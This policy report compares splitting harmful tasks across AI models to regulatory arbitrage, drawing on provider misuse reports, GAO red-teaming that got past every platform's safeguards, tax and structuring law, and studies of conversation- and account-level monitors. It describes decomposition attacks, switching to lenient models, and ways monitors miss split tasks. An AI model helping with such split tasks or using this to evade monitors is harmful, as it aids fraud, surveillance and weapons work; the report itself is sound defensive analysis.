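| Dating apps with AI personas posing as real people | Several companies' models in separate roles | At least 25,000 people talked to the personas within two weeks |
| Fake political news in Bangladesh | Claude for text, probably other companies' models for images | Videos appeared on three platforms, with no sign of a wider audience |
| Phone surveillance for Mali's intelligence service | Claude to develop the system, local models to run it | The system is in use, and banning the developer's account did not affect it |
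| Chinese software for selecting electronic warfare targets | Claude alongside a model on a private network | The developer had completed 12 versions; Anthropic banned the accounts |
| A platform reselling AI access to life scientists | More permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse | The operator returned within days of a ban, and the research continued |
| An attempt by the Chinese AI company Zhipu to copy American models' hacking skills | A move from Claude Fable to models with weaker safeguards | Zhipu gave up on Fable but continued with the other models |

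Anthropic reports that safeguards determined the choice of model in only the last two rows. In the other cases, the reasons were practical or are unknown. The Bangladeshi operation, for instance, needed images, which Claude does not generate. Using several models is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to avoid any provider's policy, and many honest businesses do it too.

The life-science platform is also less clearly harmful than the other cases. Some of its customers were working to make a virus more dangerous, and such research can help develop vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

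Zhipu was using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic objects to this partly because the copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Its investigators saw Zhipu employees switch models specifically because they thought the alternatives had weaker safeguards. This is the clearest published example of someone comparing providers' safeguards and choosing the more lenient ones.

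A user can make the same choice among one company's models. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The safeguards on its stronger models block such work, so all of the researcher's exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The models with more lenient safeguards were also less capable, so the researcher got worse help by using them.

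Two other groups split their work but sent it all to Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller parts, and Claude helped to build and test the tools. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, dividing the work so that no single session revealed its full purpose. The safeguards blocked many but not all of these requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. However, the group kept simulation tools that run without Claude.

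In regulatory arbitrage terms, the Iranian and Yemeni groups restructured the activity but stayed under one regime. Zhipu and the life-science platform changed regimes but did not need to divide a task into harmless-looking parts. Published cases that clearly combine the two are much rarer. The dating apps come closest, because they used several providers and no single conversation revealed the fraud to the model. Even so, they divided roles among the models partly according to what each could do.

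All these cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, and that case was distillation. The safeguards may have deterred people or blocked them, as they blocked the bird flu researcher. But Fable is recent, so people have had less time to misuse it, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. The company also has a commercial interest in reporting that its best safeguards work.

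### Is splitting necessary?

Splitting a task across models takes effort, so someone who can get what they want from one model has no reason to do it. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested the four most widely used AI platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini), each separately. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that every platform supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out a serious attack, in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got past them each time using common methods. GAO then confirmed, through experts and its own research, that the information was viable.

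The same seems to be true of the actual hackers in Talos's logs, most of whom persuaded models to comply without any sophisticated technique. Models sometimes objected too late. One, for example, supplied a basic tool for overloading websites before it objected to building one. If single models are this easy to misuse, a rule against combining models would stop few hackers.

This objection is strong for the safeguards of early 2026 but weakens as safeguards improve. Brown and colleagues found that splitting mattered most with the models that refused most, and the bird flu researcher and Zhipu both turned to other models after meeting stronger safeguards. A user can also get past a safeguard without escaping notice. Each of GAO's attempts set off a safeguard, which gave the provider a reason to look at the account. A user who sends only harmless-looking requests may give no such warning.

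GAO's test showed that the platforms would provide a workable plan, but it did not measure uplift either. That would require comparing the plan with what the same people could have produced without the platforms.

OpenAI's report of October 2025 is reassuring on that point. The company found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it banned any new offensive capability, or anything they could not have obtained from public sources. But the finding is more than a year old and concerns less capable models. Anthropic's report, from a year later, also describes no hacking operations that depended on an entirely new technique. It does, however, describe single operators handling dozens of victims at once, and break-ins that took two or three hours. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean gains in speed, scale and depth, which is broader than Brown and colleagues' definition. A hacker who could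 always have broken into a company, but can now do it in an afternoon, would have no uplift by their definition but a good deal by Anthropic's.

### How common is it?

None of these reports gives a rate. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Talos's sample leaves out more careful hackers because, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains, it comes from records that hackers had exposed online by accident. Most of the people in it also used closed models, which run on a provider's servers. People who work entirely with open-weight models could easily be missing from all of these sources.

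In the closest thing to a systematic count, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how much harmless work surrounds the worrying cases, but the review covered only one type of user at one company and did not count split tasks.

The most successful cases of splitting a harmful task across providers are the least likely to be reported, so the true number could be much higher than the published one. It could also be low, since GAO's and Talos's findings suggest that few people currently need to split tasks this way. One provider's records are not enough to determine which is true. OpenAI had already banned the person behind an influence operation on Claude, but it made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

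## How far the comparison with regulatory arbitrage holds

Regulators and courts have dealt with regulatory arbitrage for decades, while AI providers have only recently begun to deal with split tasks. If the two problems are similar enough, providers and governments could borrow remedies from law and finance. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Rules apply to the parts of an activity, while the harm lies in the whole.
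2. People can take each part to a rule-maker that allows it.
3. No rule-maker sees every part.
4. Putting the parts back together costs little.
5. Remedies that worked against regulatory arbitrage should therefore help against split tasks.

No published work seems to compare splitting harmful tasks across AI models with regulatory arbitrage, so the argument here is this report's own. Several works make related comparisons. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers customers who might avoid regulation by dividing the training of a large AI model among several computing companies, and likens this to money launderers' "structuring" of payments. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares Chinese technology groups that get access to American models through subsidiaries in Singapore with spyware vendors that set up companies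 abroad to escape export controls. Other writing on AI and arbitrage concerns the choices of AI companies. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, studies how countries and companies use regulation strategically, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies may pick the most accommodating of the EU's national testing programs.

### Policies cover the whole task, but safeguards check the parts

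The hybrid loan, which two countries classified differently, broke neither country's rules. A harmful task usually does break a provider's rules, even after the user divides it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examines the policies of 30 AI developers and describes such policies as legally binding documents that prohibit using a model for specific purposes. Because the purpose of a request is that of the whole task, someone who asks an innocent-looking question as the first step of a fraud has already broken a policy against fraud.

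Safeguards thus apply only to the parts of a split task, but policies also apply to the whole, so the remedy differs from the one for regulatory arbitrage. To tax the hybrid loan, a government has to write a new rule that takes into account how the other country treats the loan. An AI provider usually has the rule it needs but lacks the evidence to apply it.

Some parts of a split task can look harmful. Jones and colleagues describe a user who sends each part to the model best suited to it, so an openly malicious part can go to a weaker model that does not refuse. An effective safeguard on the weaker model would stop that part without needing information about the rest of the task. But the provider of the stronger model does not control the weaker one, and it receives only requests that it would allow.

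### The permissive model may be the weaker one

Users do have a choice of rules. The 30 policies contained 127 distinct restrictions, and the number and type varied widely from policy to policy. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that state-sponsored hackers moved their research to models they ran themselves after being banned from the leading companies' models. Cisco sells security products, and Talos makes this point while arguing that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage.

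A user who switches to a more permissive AI model may get worse answers, because models also differ in ability. Pollman quotes Riles's view that in regulatory arbitrage, by contrast, "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice". A bank that swaps a share for a derivative, for example, gets the same payoff.

Pollman's history of online music sharing includes a similar trade-off. The designers of the file-sharing network Gnutella tried to avoid the legal problems that eventually brought down Napster by using almost no intermediaries. Nobody owned or controlled the network. This avoided legal liability, but the network was unstable and performed poorly. Its successor Kazaa brought back some central structure and worked better. After a lawsuit in the Netherlands, Kazaa's founders sold it to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law.

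Splitting a task reduces the loss of quality because the user needs to send the weaker model only the parts that the stronger one would refuse. Suppose a task has seven parts, the user needs all of them to be right, and errors are independent. A permissive model that gets each part right 70% of the time completes the task with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If five of the parts can go to a stronger model that is right 95% of the time, the probability rises to 0.95⁵ × 0.7², or about 38%. If the permissive model also gets each part right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 70% of the time, and the user has little reason to split it.

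These figures are invented, and real users can check and correct answers. Still, the arithmetic suggests that splitting matters most when permissive models are good enough for some parts of a task but not all. As permissive models improve, users have more freedom to choose a model but less need to combine several.

### What each rule-maker can find out

In some regulatory arbitrage, a rule-maker does see every part of the arrangement. The agencies that regulated conduits knew how the arrangement worked. Tax offices see less, but they can reconstruct an arrangement they suspect, because taxpayers file under their real names, have to keep records and must usually produce them on request.

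An AI provider can read its own records, but it cannot make a user explain a request or reveal what another company's model answered, and it may not know who the user is. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The company could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models entirely (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30 (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). A provider that cannot establish a customer's nationality is unlikely to know what that customer is doing elsewhere.

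*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better monitoring of requests cannot fully solve this problem. A provider may receive several harmless requests from what appear to be different customers, who could be strangers or could be sharing the answers elsewhere. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, a monitor that uses only those records has to treat both cases alike. To do better, the provider needs something else, such as reliable evidence of identity, a way to make new identities harder or more expensive to create, or control over how people use the answers.

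Police can sometimes recover the whole sequence from a suspect's computer, much as Talos recovered hackers' prompt logs. But they need a suspect first, and they often don't have one until the harm is done. The claim that nobody sees every part fits tasks split across providers better than it fits much of regulatory arbitrage. It does not fit users who send every request to one provider from one account.

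### Combining answers is cheap, but acting on them may not be

A firm that practices regulatory arbitrage has to maintain its arrangement through contracts. A bank that used a conduit, for example, had to guarantee the conduit's debts and keep finding buyers for them, which was profitable only because the saving in capital was larger than the cost.

An AI user who divides a task already has the answers and needs no contract to combine them. The user also doesn't need many providers, since two models may be enough. By contrast, *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer trying to keep a next-generation training run below a legal threshold would have to spread it over more than ten computing companies, and few companies can supply computing on that scale.

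A user who has collected correct answers still has to turn them into a fraud, a break-in or a weapon. The novices in Talos's logs could not improve the tools that models had built for them, and the Yemeni group had a guided rocket design but apparently had not tested it successfully. Reassembly is easiest when the harmful product is itself text, images or code. When the user also needs materials, equipment or practical skill, combining the answers may be a small part of the total effort and expense. The premise therefore holds much better for some harms than for others.

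### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

A bigger difference is that regulatory arbitrage is often lawful. Lawyers call it avoidance when someone lowers a legal burden lawfully, and evasion when they break the law to do it. The law professor Leo Katz uses the word "avoision" for cases "in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion", in the words of the Kirkus review of his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*.

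The Boston Fed's *From Our Bookshelf* (1999) retells an example from the book. A rich shoemaker wants a tax deduction for a yearly gift of $1,000 to his son, but the law allows no deduction for gifts. His attorney suggests he give the son $10,000 and then ask to borrow it back. At 10%, he would pay the son $1,000 a year in interest, which a business can usually deduct. Each step is an ordinary transaction, but together they amount to the deductible gift the law does not allow.

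Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent and makes economic sense. Splitting a harmful task usually fails the first condition. Each request may look permissible on its own, but the user is breaking a binding policy and often intends a crime.

| Arrangement | Does it break the law? | Does it break a provider's policy? |
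|---|---|---|
| A hybrid loan that neither country taxes | No, unless a country has a rule against it | No provider is involved |
| A fraud divided among several models | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful research divided to get past a provider's filter | Usually not | Often |

Lawful research is the closest of these AI cases to avoision. Partnoy proposes judging regulatory arbitrage partly by whether the people doing it reasonably believe that their transaction deserves the favorable treatment it gets. A biologist who thinks a filter is too broad might reasonably believe that their request deserves an answer, but someone planning a fraud could not.

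The comparison still partly holds for clearly criminal tasks such as fraud. What a safeguard can detect does not depend on whether the user's goal is lawful, and the mismatch between parts and whole, the choice of models and the lack of shared information are all still present. Courts and governments tolerate much avoidance, but that tolerance does not extend to these tasks, because a provider has no reason to respect a user's freedom to arrange a crime in the most convenient way.

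Disclosure also affects the two practices differently. Telling both tax offices about a hybrid loan would not by itself make it taxable, but a user who described an entire harmful task would normally be refused under the provider's existing policy. Better information can therefore do more against split tasks than against lawful, open arbitrage.

### Companies that avoid AI law

Yew and colleagues write about how AI companies, rather than users, might reduce their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is regulatory arbitrage in the ordinary sense. They cite estimates that bringing a system into compliance could cost up to €400,000, while breaking the law can bring a fine of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company therefore has reason to look for a cheaper way to comply with the Act's wording.

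They sort the possible methods into three tiers. In the first, a company tries to escape the act altogether, for example by having a person pass on an AI system's advice and arguing that the person, not the system, made the decision. In the second, it claims an exemption, perhaps by presenting commercial work as scientific research. In the third, it accepts that the act applies but seeks a category with lighter requirements. The act treats AI systems intended for education as high-risk, so a company might present such a system as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

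Most of these methods are hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act because the law was new, and they relied partly on precedents from other fields. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but were not technically "genetically modified".

A government can use familiar legal tools against such a company, which, unlike an anonymous user, has a registered name, records and assets that a court can reach. The two problems can overlap, however. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might claim the act's open-source exemption while releasing a model without its safety classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests or answers. A user looking for a permissive model could then benefit from that company's avoidance of the law.

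### What restrains an anonymous user

Firms exploit fewer of the many differences between laws than they could. Pollman reviews five constraints on them that Fleischer identified: legal, transaction-cost, professional, ethical and political. Most of these constraints restrain a company because it has a name, advisers and future dealings with the authorities.

The legal constraints are mainly anti-avoidance rules, which let an authority look past the form of a transaction to its economic substance. A provider's ban on harmful purposes plays a similar role for AI users, and criminal law also applies to them. But enforcing either one requires someone to notice the misuse and identify the user.

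Transaction costs include finding a partner, bargaining and making sure the other side performs. An AI user accepts standard terms without bargaining, but still has to pay for access, spend time dividing the task and accept any loss of quality from using a weaker model. These transaction costs are small, but they probably restrain an anonymous user more than anything else on Fleischer's list, and providers can raise some of them.

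Professional and ethical constraints work largely through lawyers, who have moral duties and risk their reputations when they advise on aggressive plans. Fleischer considers these constraints almost trivial in practice, even for corporate deals. An anonymous user doesn't need a lawyer, and someone planning a serious crime has probably already set ethics aside. An AI model can partly take the lawyer's place by refusing to help, but only if the conversation reveals the plan.

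Political constraints matter to companies that need the government's goodwill, for example to get a merger approved. Pollman adds "social license", the public approval a business needs to operate. Uber classified its drivers as contractors, which spared it the costs of employing them, and fought with regulators around the world. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew its license, partly because companies in the Uber group had used software to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber won the license back in 2018 after accepting new local management and an independent board. Pollman notes that this kind of pressure works only when the public can see what a company is doing. The public cannot put the same pressure on an AI user it cannot identify.

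Some people who misuse AI do work for large organizations. The Atlantic Council reports that OpenAI suspended developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba over suspected distillation. It also reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, with possible sanctions. Political pressure may restrain a company like Zhipu if it wants to keep its foreign customers and suppliers, but it is unlikely to affect an individual fraudster.

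### Company policies are not laws

AI providers write and enforce their own policies, without a legislature or a court. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* finds that developers alone decide which uses are acceptable and rarely reveal how they enforce their decisions. Two providers with identical policies may differ greatly in how strictly they enforce them, as the American bank supervisors did, and outsiders would have trouble measuring the difference.

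A provider can close a gap in its rules faster than a legislature can, but it can loosen those rules just as fast. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, at a time of intense competition. Customers can also leave a provider because it is strict. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

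Governments can override a company's policy, as the Commerce Department did by order in June 2026. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority for that order plausible, though the facts were still unclear. A law could therefore require what providers will not agree to among themselves, at least from companies within the government's jurisdiction.

Courts can also undo much of what a taxpayer gains from an arrangement. If a court decides that the hybrid loan is really a share, the tax office can, even years later, collect the missing 15 in tax, with interest. An AI provider cannot take back an answer. Sun and colleagues note that even if it stops a reply halfway, it cannot recall the text it has already sent. Punishing the user later may deter others, but the user still has the information.

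Still, a provider can stop a split task even if it misses the first request. The user needs every part, so blocking one that is hard to get elsewhere can be enough. The provider can succeed if it recognizes the task before sending the last such part, whereas a tax office can succeed long after the transaction is complete.

### Whether the remedies carry over

The argument for borrowing remedies depends on whether those remedies worked. Tax scholar David Elkins, in a 2024 article summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Elkins* (2026), describes a continuing contest in which courts and lawmakers deny tax benefits to transactions whose main purpose is avoidance, planners find a way around the new restriction, and the authorities respond again. Sandroni and Katz (2023), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, go further, proving that every legal system that meets their definition of reasonable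 is highly open to schemes that involve no lie and no violation of the law, and that rules against such schemes can have only limited success.

The absence of conduits in Spain and Portugal suggests that even limited success can be worthwhile. The proof also concerns schemes carried out openly, while a user who splits a harmful task depends on hiding its purpose. It therefore gives more reason for pessimism about stopping companies from avoiding AI law than about stopping users from evading safeguards.

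Open-weight models are a harder problem. Gloukhovtsev observes that research on regulatory arbitrage had not yet given policy makers a way to prevent it when they can neither harmonize the rules nor limit access to the market that makes it possible. Governments are in a similar position once people have downloaded a capable model. They can regulate later releases, but they cannot easily add new safeguards to private copies or withdraw them.

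The similarities therefore support a narrower claim than the fifth premise. A legal remedy is likely to help against split tasks if it lets someone recognize the whole task before the user has all the answers, or makes the harmful result harder to achieve afterwards. Remedies that depend on a known taxpayer, a public reputation or a court's power to reverse a transaction are better suited to the companies that Yew and colleagues describe.

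## Judging the steps together

Tax courts have long had to decide when several lawful steps should count as a single transaction. Under the principle lawyers call substance over form, the law should judge an arrangement by what it does, not by how its makers label or divide it. Courts can't combine steps automatically, because most people who take several related steps are not avoiding tax. AI monitors face the same difficulty with related requests.

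### Combining steps in tax law

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had handed her the shares, she would have owed income tax on them as a dividend. However, shareholders owed no tax on shares they received in a corporate reorganization. The tax statute's definition of a reorganization included a transfer of assets to another company that the same shareholders controlled.

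On September 18, 1928, Gregory set up a company, Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. On September 24 she dissolved Averill and received its only assets, the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for $133,333. After deducting a cost of $57,325, she reported a capital gain of $76,008. The tax authorities treated the entire $133,333 as a dividend.

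The transfer met every element of the statutory definition, and the court accepted that Averill was a valid company. It also accepted that people may use lawful means to pay less tax, or none. Gregory still lost, because the justices read "reorganization" to mean the reorganization of a business, and this transfer had nothing to do with the business of either company. Averill only passed on the shares. The decision therefore did not depend on Gregory's wish to save tax. If Averill is disregarded, a company gave some of its property to its owner, which is a dividend.

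British judges were more inclined to take documents at face value. A 1936 decision involving the Duke of Westminster barred courts from looking behind a genuine transaction to some supposed underlying substance. In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, kept this rule but limited its scope.

Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The scheme created two assets and shifted value from one to the other. Ramsay would sell the first at a loss it could deduct and the second at a matching gain it hoped would be exempt. A finance house lent the money and automatically got it back at the end. Ramsay ended with the same money it had started with, minus the fee and some expenses.

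Lord Wilberforce wrote that the Westminster rule does not make a court look at a transaction "in blinkers", without its context. If the parties intended several steps to operate as a series, the court could apply tax law to the series, even if no contract required them to complete every step. There was no such contract in *Ramsay*, but in practice nobody was likely to stop halfway. vLex's report of a later case, *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd*, includes Wilberforce's conclusion that the tax statute was not concerned with losses that appear and then disappear within one planned operation. In *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson*, Lord Fraser restated the principle more generally, saying that the tax on a preordained series usually depends on the result of the whole series.

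The Ramsay principle has limits. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that some tax rules concern one specific transaction, so a court cannot consider related ones. The principle may also not apply to steps with a real commercial purpose. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court decided a case about a partnership, HFFX, that had passed profits to its partners indirectly. The tax authority, HMRC, argued that these profits had been the partners' own share from the start. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v HFFX LLP* reports that the court refused to apply Ramsay, because the arrangement was neither artificial nor circular and helped the firm to retain and motivate staff. According to Ten Old Square's *Supreme Court gives judgement in HFFX LLP v HMRC* (2026), the partners still lost because the court held that the payments were taxable income in their hands.

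### Three tests for combining steps

American courts have no single test for when to combine steps. The U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987) describes three.

Under the binding commitment test, a court combines the steps only if the taxpayer was already legally obliged to take the later ones when they took the first. This makes the tax result predictable, but a taxpayer can avoid the test by not committing to the later steps in advance.

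Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether the early steps would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series".

The end result test is the broadest. Under this test, a court combines the steps if they were prearranged parts of a single transaction that the taxpayer intended from the outset. The test is harder for taxpayers to manipulate but also harder to plan around, because the outcome depends on what a judge later believes they intended.

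Suppose that Ana owns a restaurant company, and a large chain offers to take it over in exchange for shares in the chain. As the law stood in the 1970s, Ana could defer the tax if she kept a stake in the combined business, but not if she was really selling for cash. She accepts the shares and sells them all six months later. The three tests give these results:

| Ana's position when she accepted the shares | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
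|---|---|---|---|
| The merger agreement obliged her to sell them | One cash sale | One cash sale | One cash sale |
| She could keep them, but would have refused the merger without a promise that she could sell | Two transactions | One cash sale | One cash sale |
| She would have accepted the merger anyway, but already planned to sell | Two transactions | Two transactions | One cash sale |
| She meant to keep them and changed her mind when the price rose | Two transactions | Two transactions | Two transactions |

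Ana does exactly the same things in every row. A court could tell the rows apart only with evidence about her obligations and intentions.

Two real takeovers by McDonald's illustrate this. The owners of one group of restaurants wanted only cash, while McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. In 1973 they agreed on shares that the owners could soon sell, and the owners sold almost all of them six months after the merger. The Tax Court treated the merger and the sale as separate because nothing had required the owners to sell. In 1982 an appeals court applied the interdependence test and reversed that decision, concluding that the owners would certainly have refused the merger without guarantees that they could sell. They were in the same position as Ana in the second row.

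In the Penrod case, three brothers and a brother-in-law exchanged their McDonald's restaurants for shares in May 1975 and sold about 90% of the shares in January 1976. The tax authorities argued that the group had planned the sale from the start. Its leader, Jack Penrod, had incorporated a rival restaurant chain the day after the merger and needed money for it. The court decided that the group had originally meant to keep the shares, as Ana did in the last row. Penrod had never asked McDonald's for cash. He did not take his first chance to have the shares registered for sale, in August, and in October his representative told a bank that he would keep about $2 million worth. He acted only in November, after the price had risen from about $44 to $58.

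The two groups took much the same steps with the same buyer. The difference lay in the history of the negotiations, a bank letter and the testimony of the people involved.

Steps can also be related without depending on each other. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* summarizes a 2010 case about a family that gave a buyer options on three parcels of land at a reduced price. The tax authorities wanted to combine the three sales, but the court kept them separate because the buyer didn't have to buy all three and could have bought any one alone, depending on how much money Congress provided.

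### Adding up cash

Tax courts judge after the event whether to combine steps, but American banks have to add up cash transactions as they occur. A bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and the bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and later that day $6,000 in his employer's. A bank that knows of both deposits has to report $11,000.

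The duty to report depends on what the institution knows, which may be much more than an employee at one counter knows. In another case that FinCEN considered, a customer gave cash to two agents of the same money transfer firm on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the firm knew about both, so the rule requires it to file a report if the total exceeds $10,000.

Adding up one bank's transactions does not help when a customer uses several banks. Congress dealt with this in 1986 by making it a crime to "structure" a transaction, which means breaking it up to evade the report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived entry in its manual for prosecutors, Congress was responding to drug money laundering, and several appeals courts had not considered structuring a crime.

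The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) show how the law applies across institutions. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went to different banks, bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each, and took the checks to the casino. Each purchase was too small for the bank to have to report. The government did not claim that the cash came from a crime, and prosecuted him only for dividing it.

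A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people may divide cash for reasons that are not obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide money from a former spouse.

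Within the year, Congress dropped the requirement that structuring be done "willfully." Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant acted to evade the report, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew this was a crime. Ginsburg's shopkeeper would now be guilty, but not a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 because that is what the shop earned.

Banks cannot easily tell these two shopkeepers apart. They must also file suspicious activity reports, and many filed them on customers whose deposits were just close to the threshold. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that, under guidance from October 2025, an amount near $10,000 does not by itself require a report; the bank must know or have reason to suspect that the customer is breaking the law. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* adds that Treasury Under Secretary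 Hurley called the time and money spent on reporting legitimate businesses for structuring inefficient and unnecessary.

### What an AI monitor can see

An AI provider can decide how much of its users' activity a monitor reads. The broader the view, the more kinds of split task the monitor could recognize:

| What the monitor reads | What it could recognize | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A request that is harmful by itself | How requests fit together |
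| One conversation | A task divided within that conversation | Parts in other conversations |
| One account | A task divided among one user's conversations | Parts sent from other accounts |
| All accounts at one provider | Related requests from different accounts | Parts sent to other providers or to a privately run model |

Reading more requests also costs more and exposes more harmless users to scrutiny. The extra information is useful only if a monitor can tell a harmful series of requests from the many harmless ones.

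### Monitors that read a conversation

Chen, Joshi and colleagues developed a monitor for divided tasks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitor reads the conversation up to each new message and judges the intent of the tasks together. Chen and colleagues tested it on harmful tasks after people had checked how each was divided. They found that the harm was harder to recognize when the conversation also contained unrelated harmless requests.

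In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations, including the sequential monitor. They measured overall detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

They also measured whether the first flag came at the right time. They defined a "harm window" that opens when the AI agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In the divided tasks, the window was typically 10 messages long. The table shows results for four configurations that used the same AI model, with false positive rates of at most 10%:

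| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the AI's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the AI's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts relevant passages, then judges those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

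Even a monitor that read only the current message flagged most of the harmful conversations, which suggests that many of them contained a step that was recognizably harmful by itself. A task in which every step looked innocent would presumably be harder to detect, so the high AUC scores may overstate how well the monitors work.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Some were only slightly early, because the sequential monitor tended to flag the user's message just before the AI acted on it. If those flags are counted as on time, its timing was about as good as that of the monitor that judged the AI's actions. A provider trying to prevent harm might well prefer a flag at that point. Much earlier flags are harder to justify. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, one came in a conversation that had contained nothing harmful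 up to that point.

The timing results may somewhat overstate or understate how well the flags were timed. The researchers picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data, and fixing it in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. AI models also decided where each harm window began. When a second model labeled 40 of the conversations, it chose exactly the same message only about two-thirds of the time, so some flags counted as early may reflect a debatable label.

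Even when the AI refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to act harmfully, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28–48% of the conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the AI did nothing wrong. A provider that wants to know who is attempting misuse might reasonably disagree, and structuring law likewise punishes attempts.

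### Monitors that read across conversations and accounts

A monitor for a whole account needs a way to select which earlier requests to keep, since an active user's history may be too long to reread each time. In 2025 work on misuse uplift, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and showed them to a second AI model with each new request. With the larger of two judging models, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. With the smaller model, which the researchers had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

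Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, extended the idea to all accounts at one provider. They call a harmful task divided among several accounts a campaign. Comparing each new conversation with every earlier one would be too slow, so their monitor works in stages:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
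2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this with the average embedding of each existing group of conversations and adds the conversation to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
3. Each group keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. If the new request is suspicious by itself, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a second AI model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

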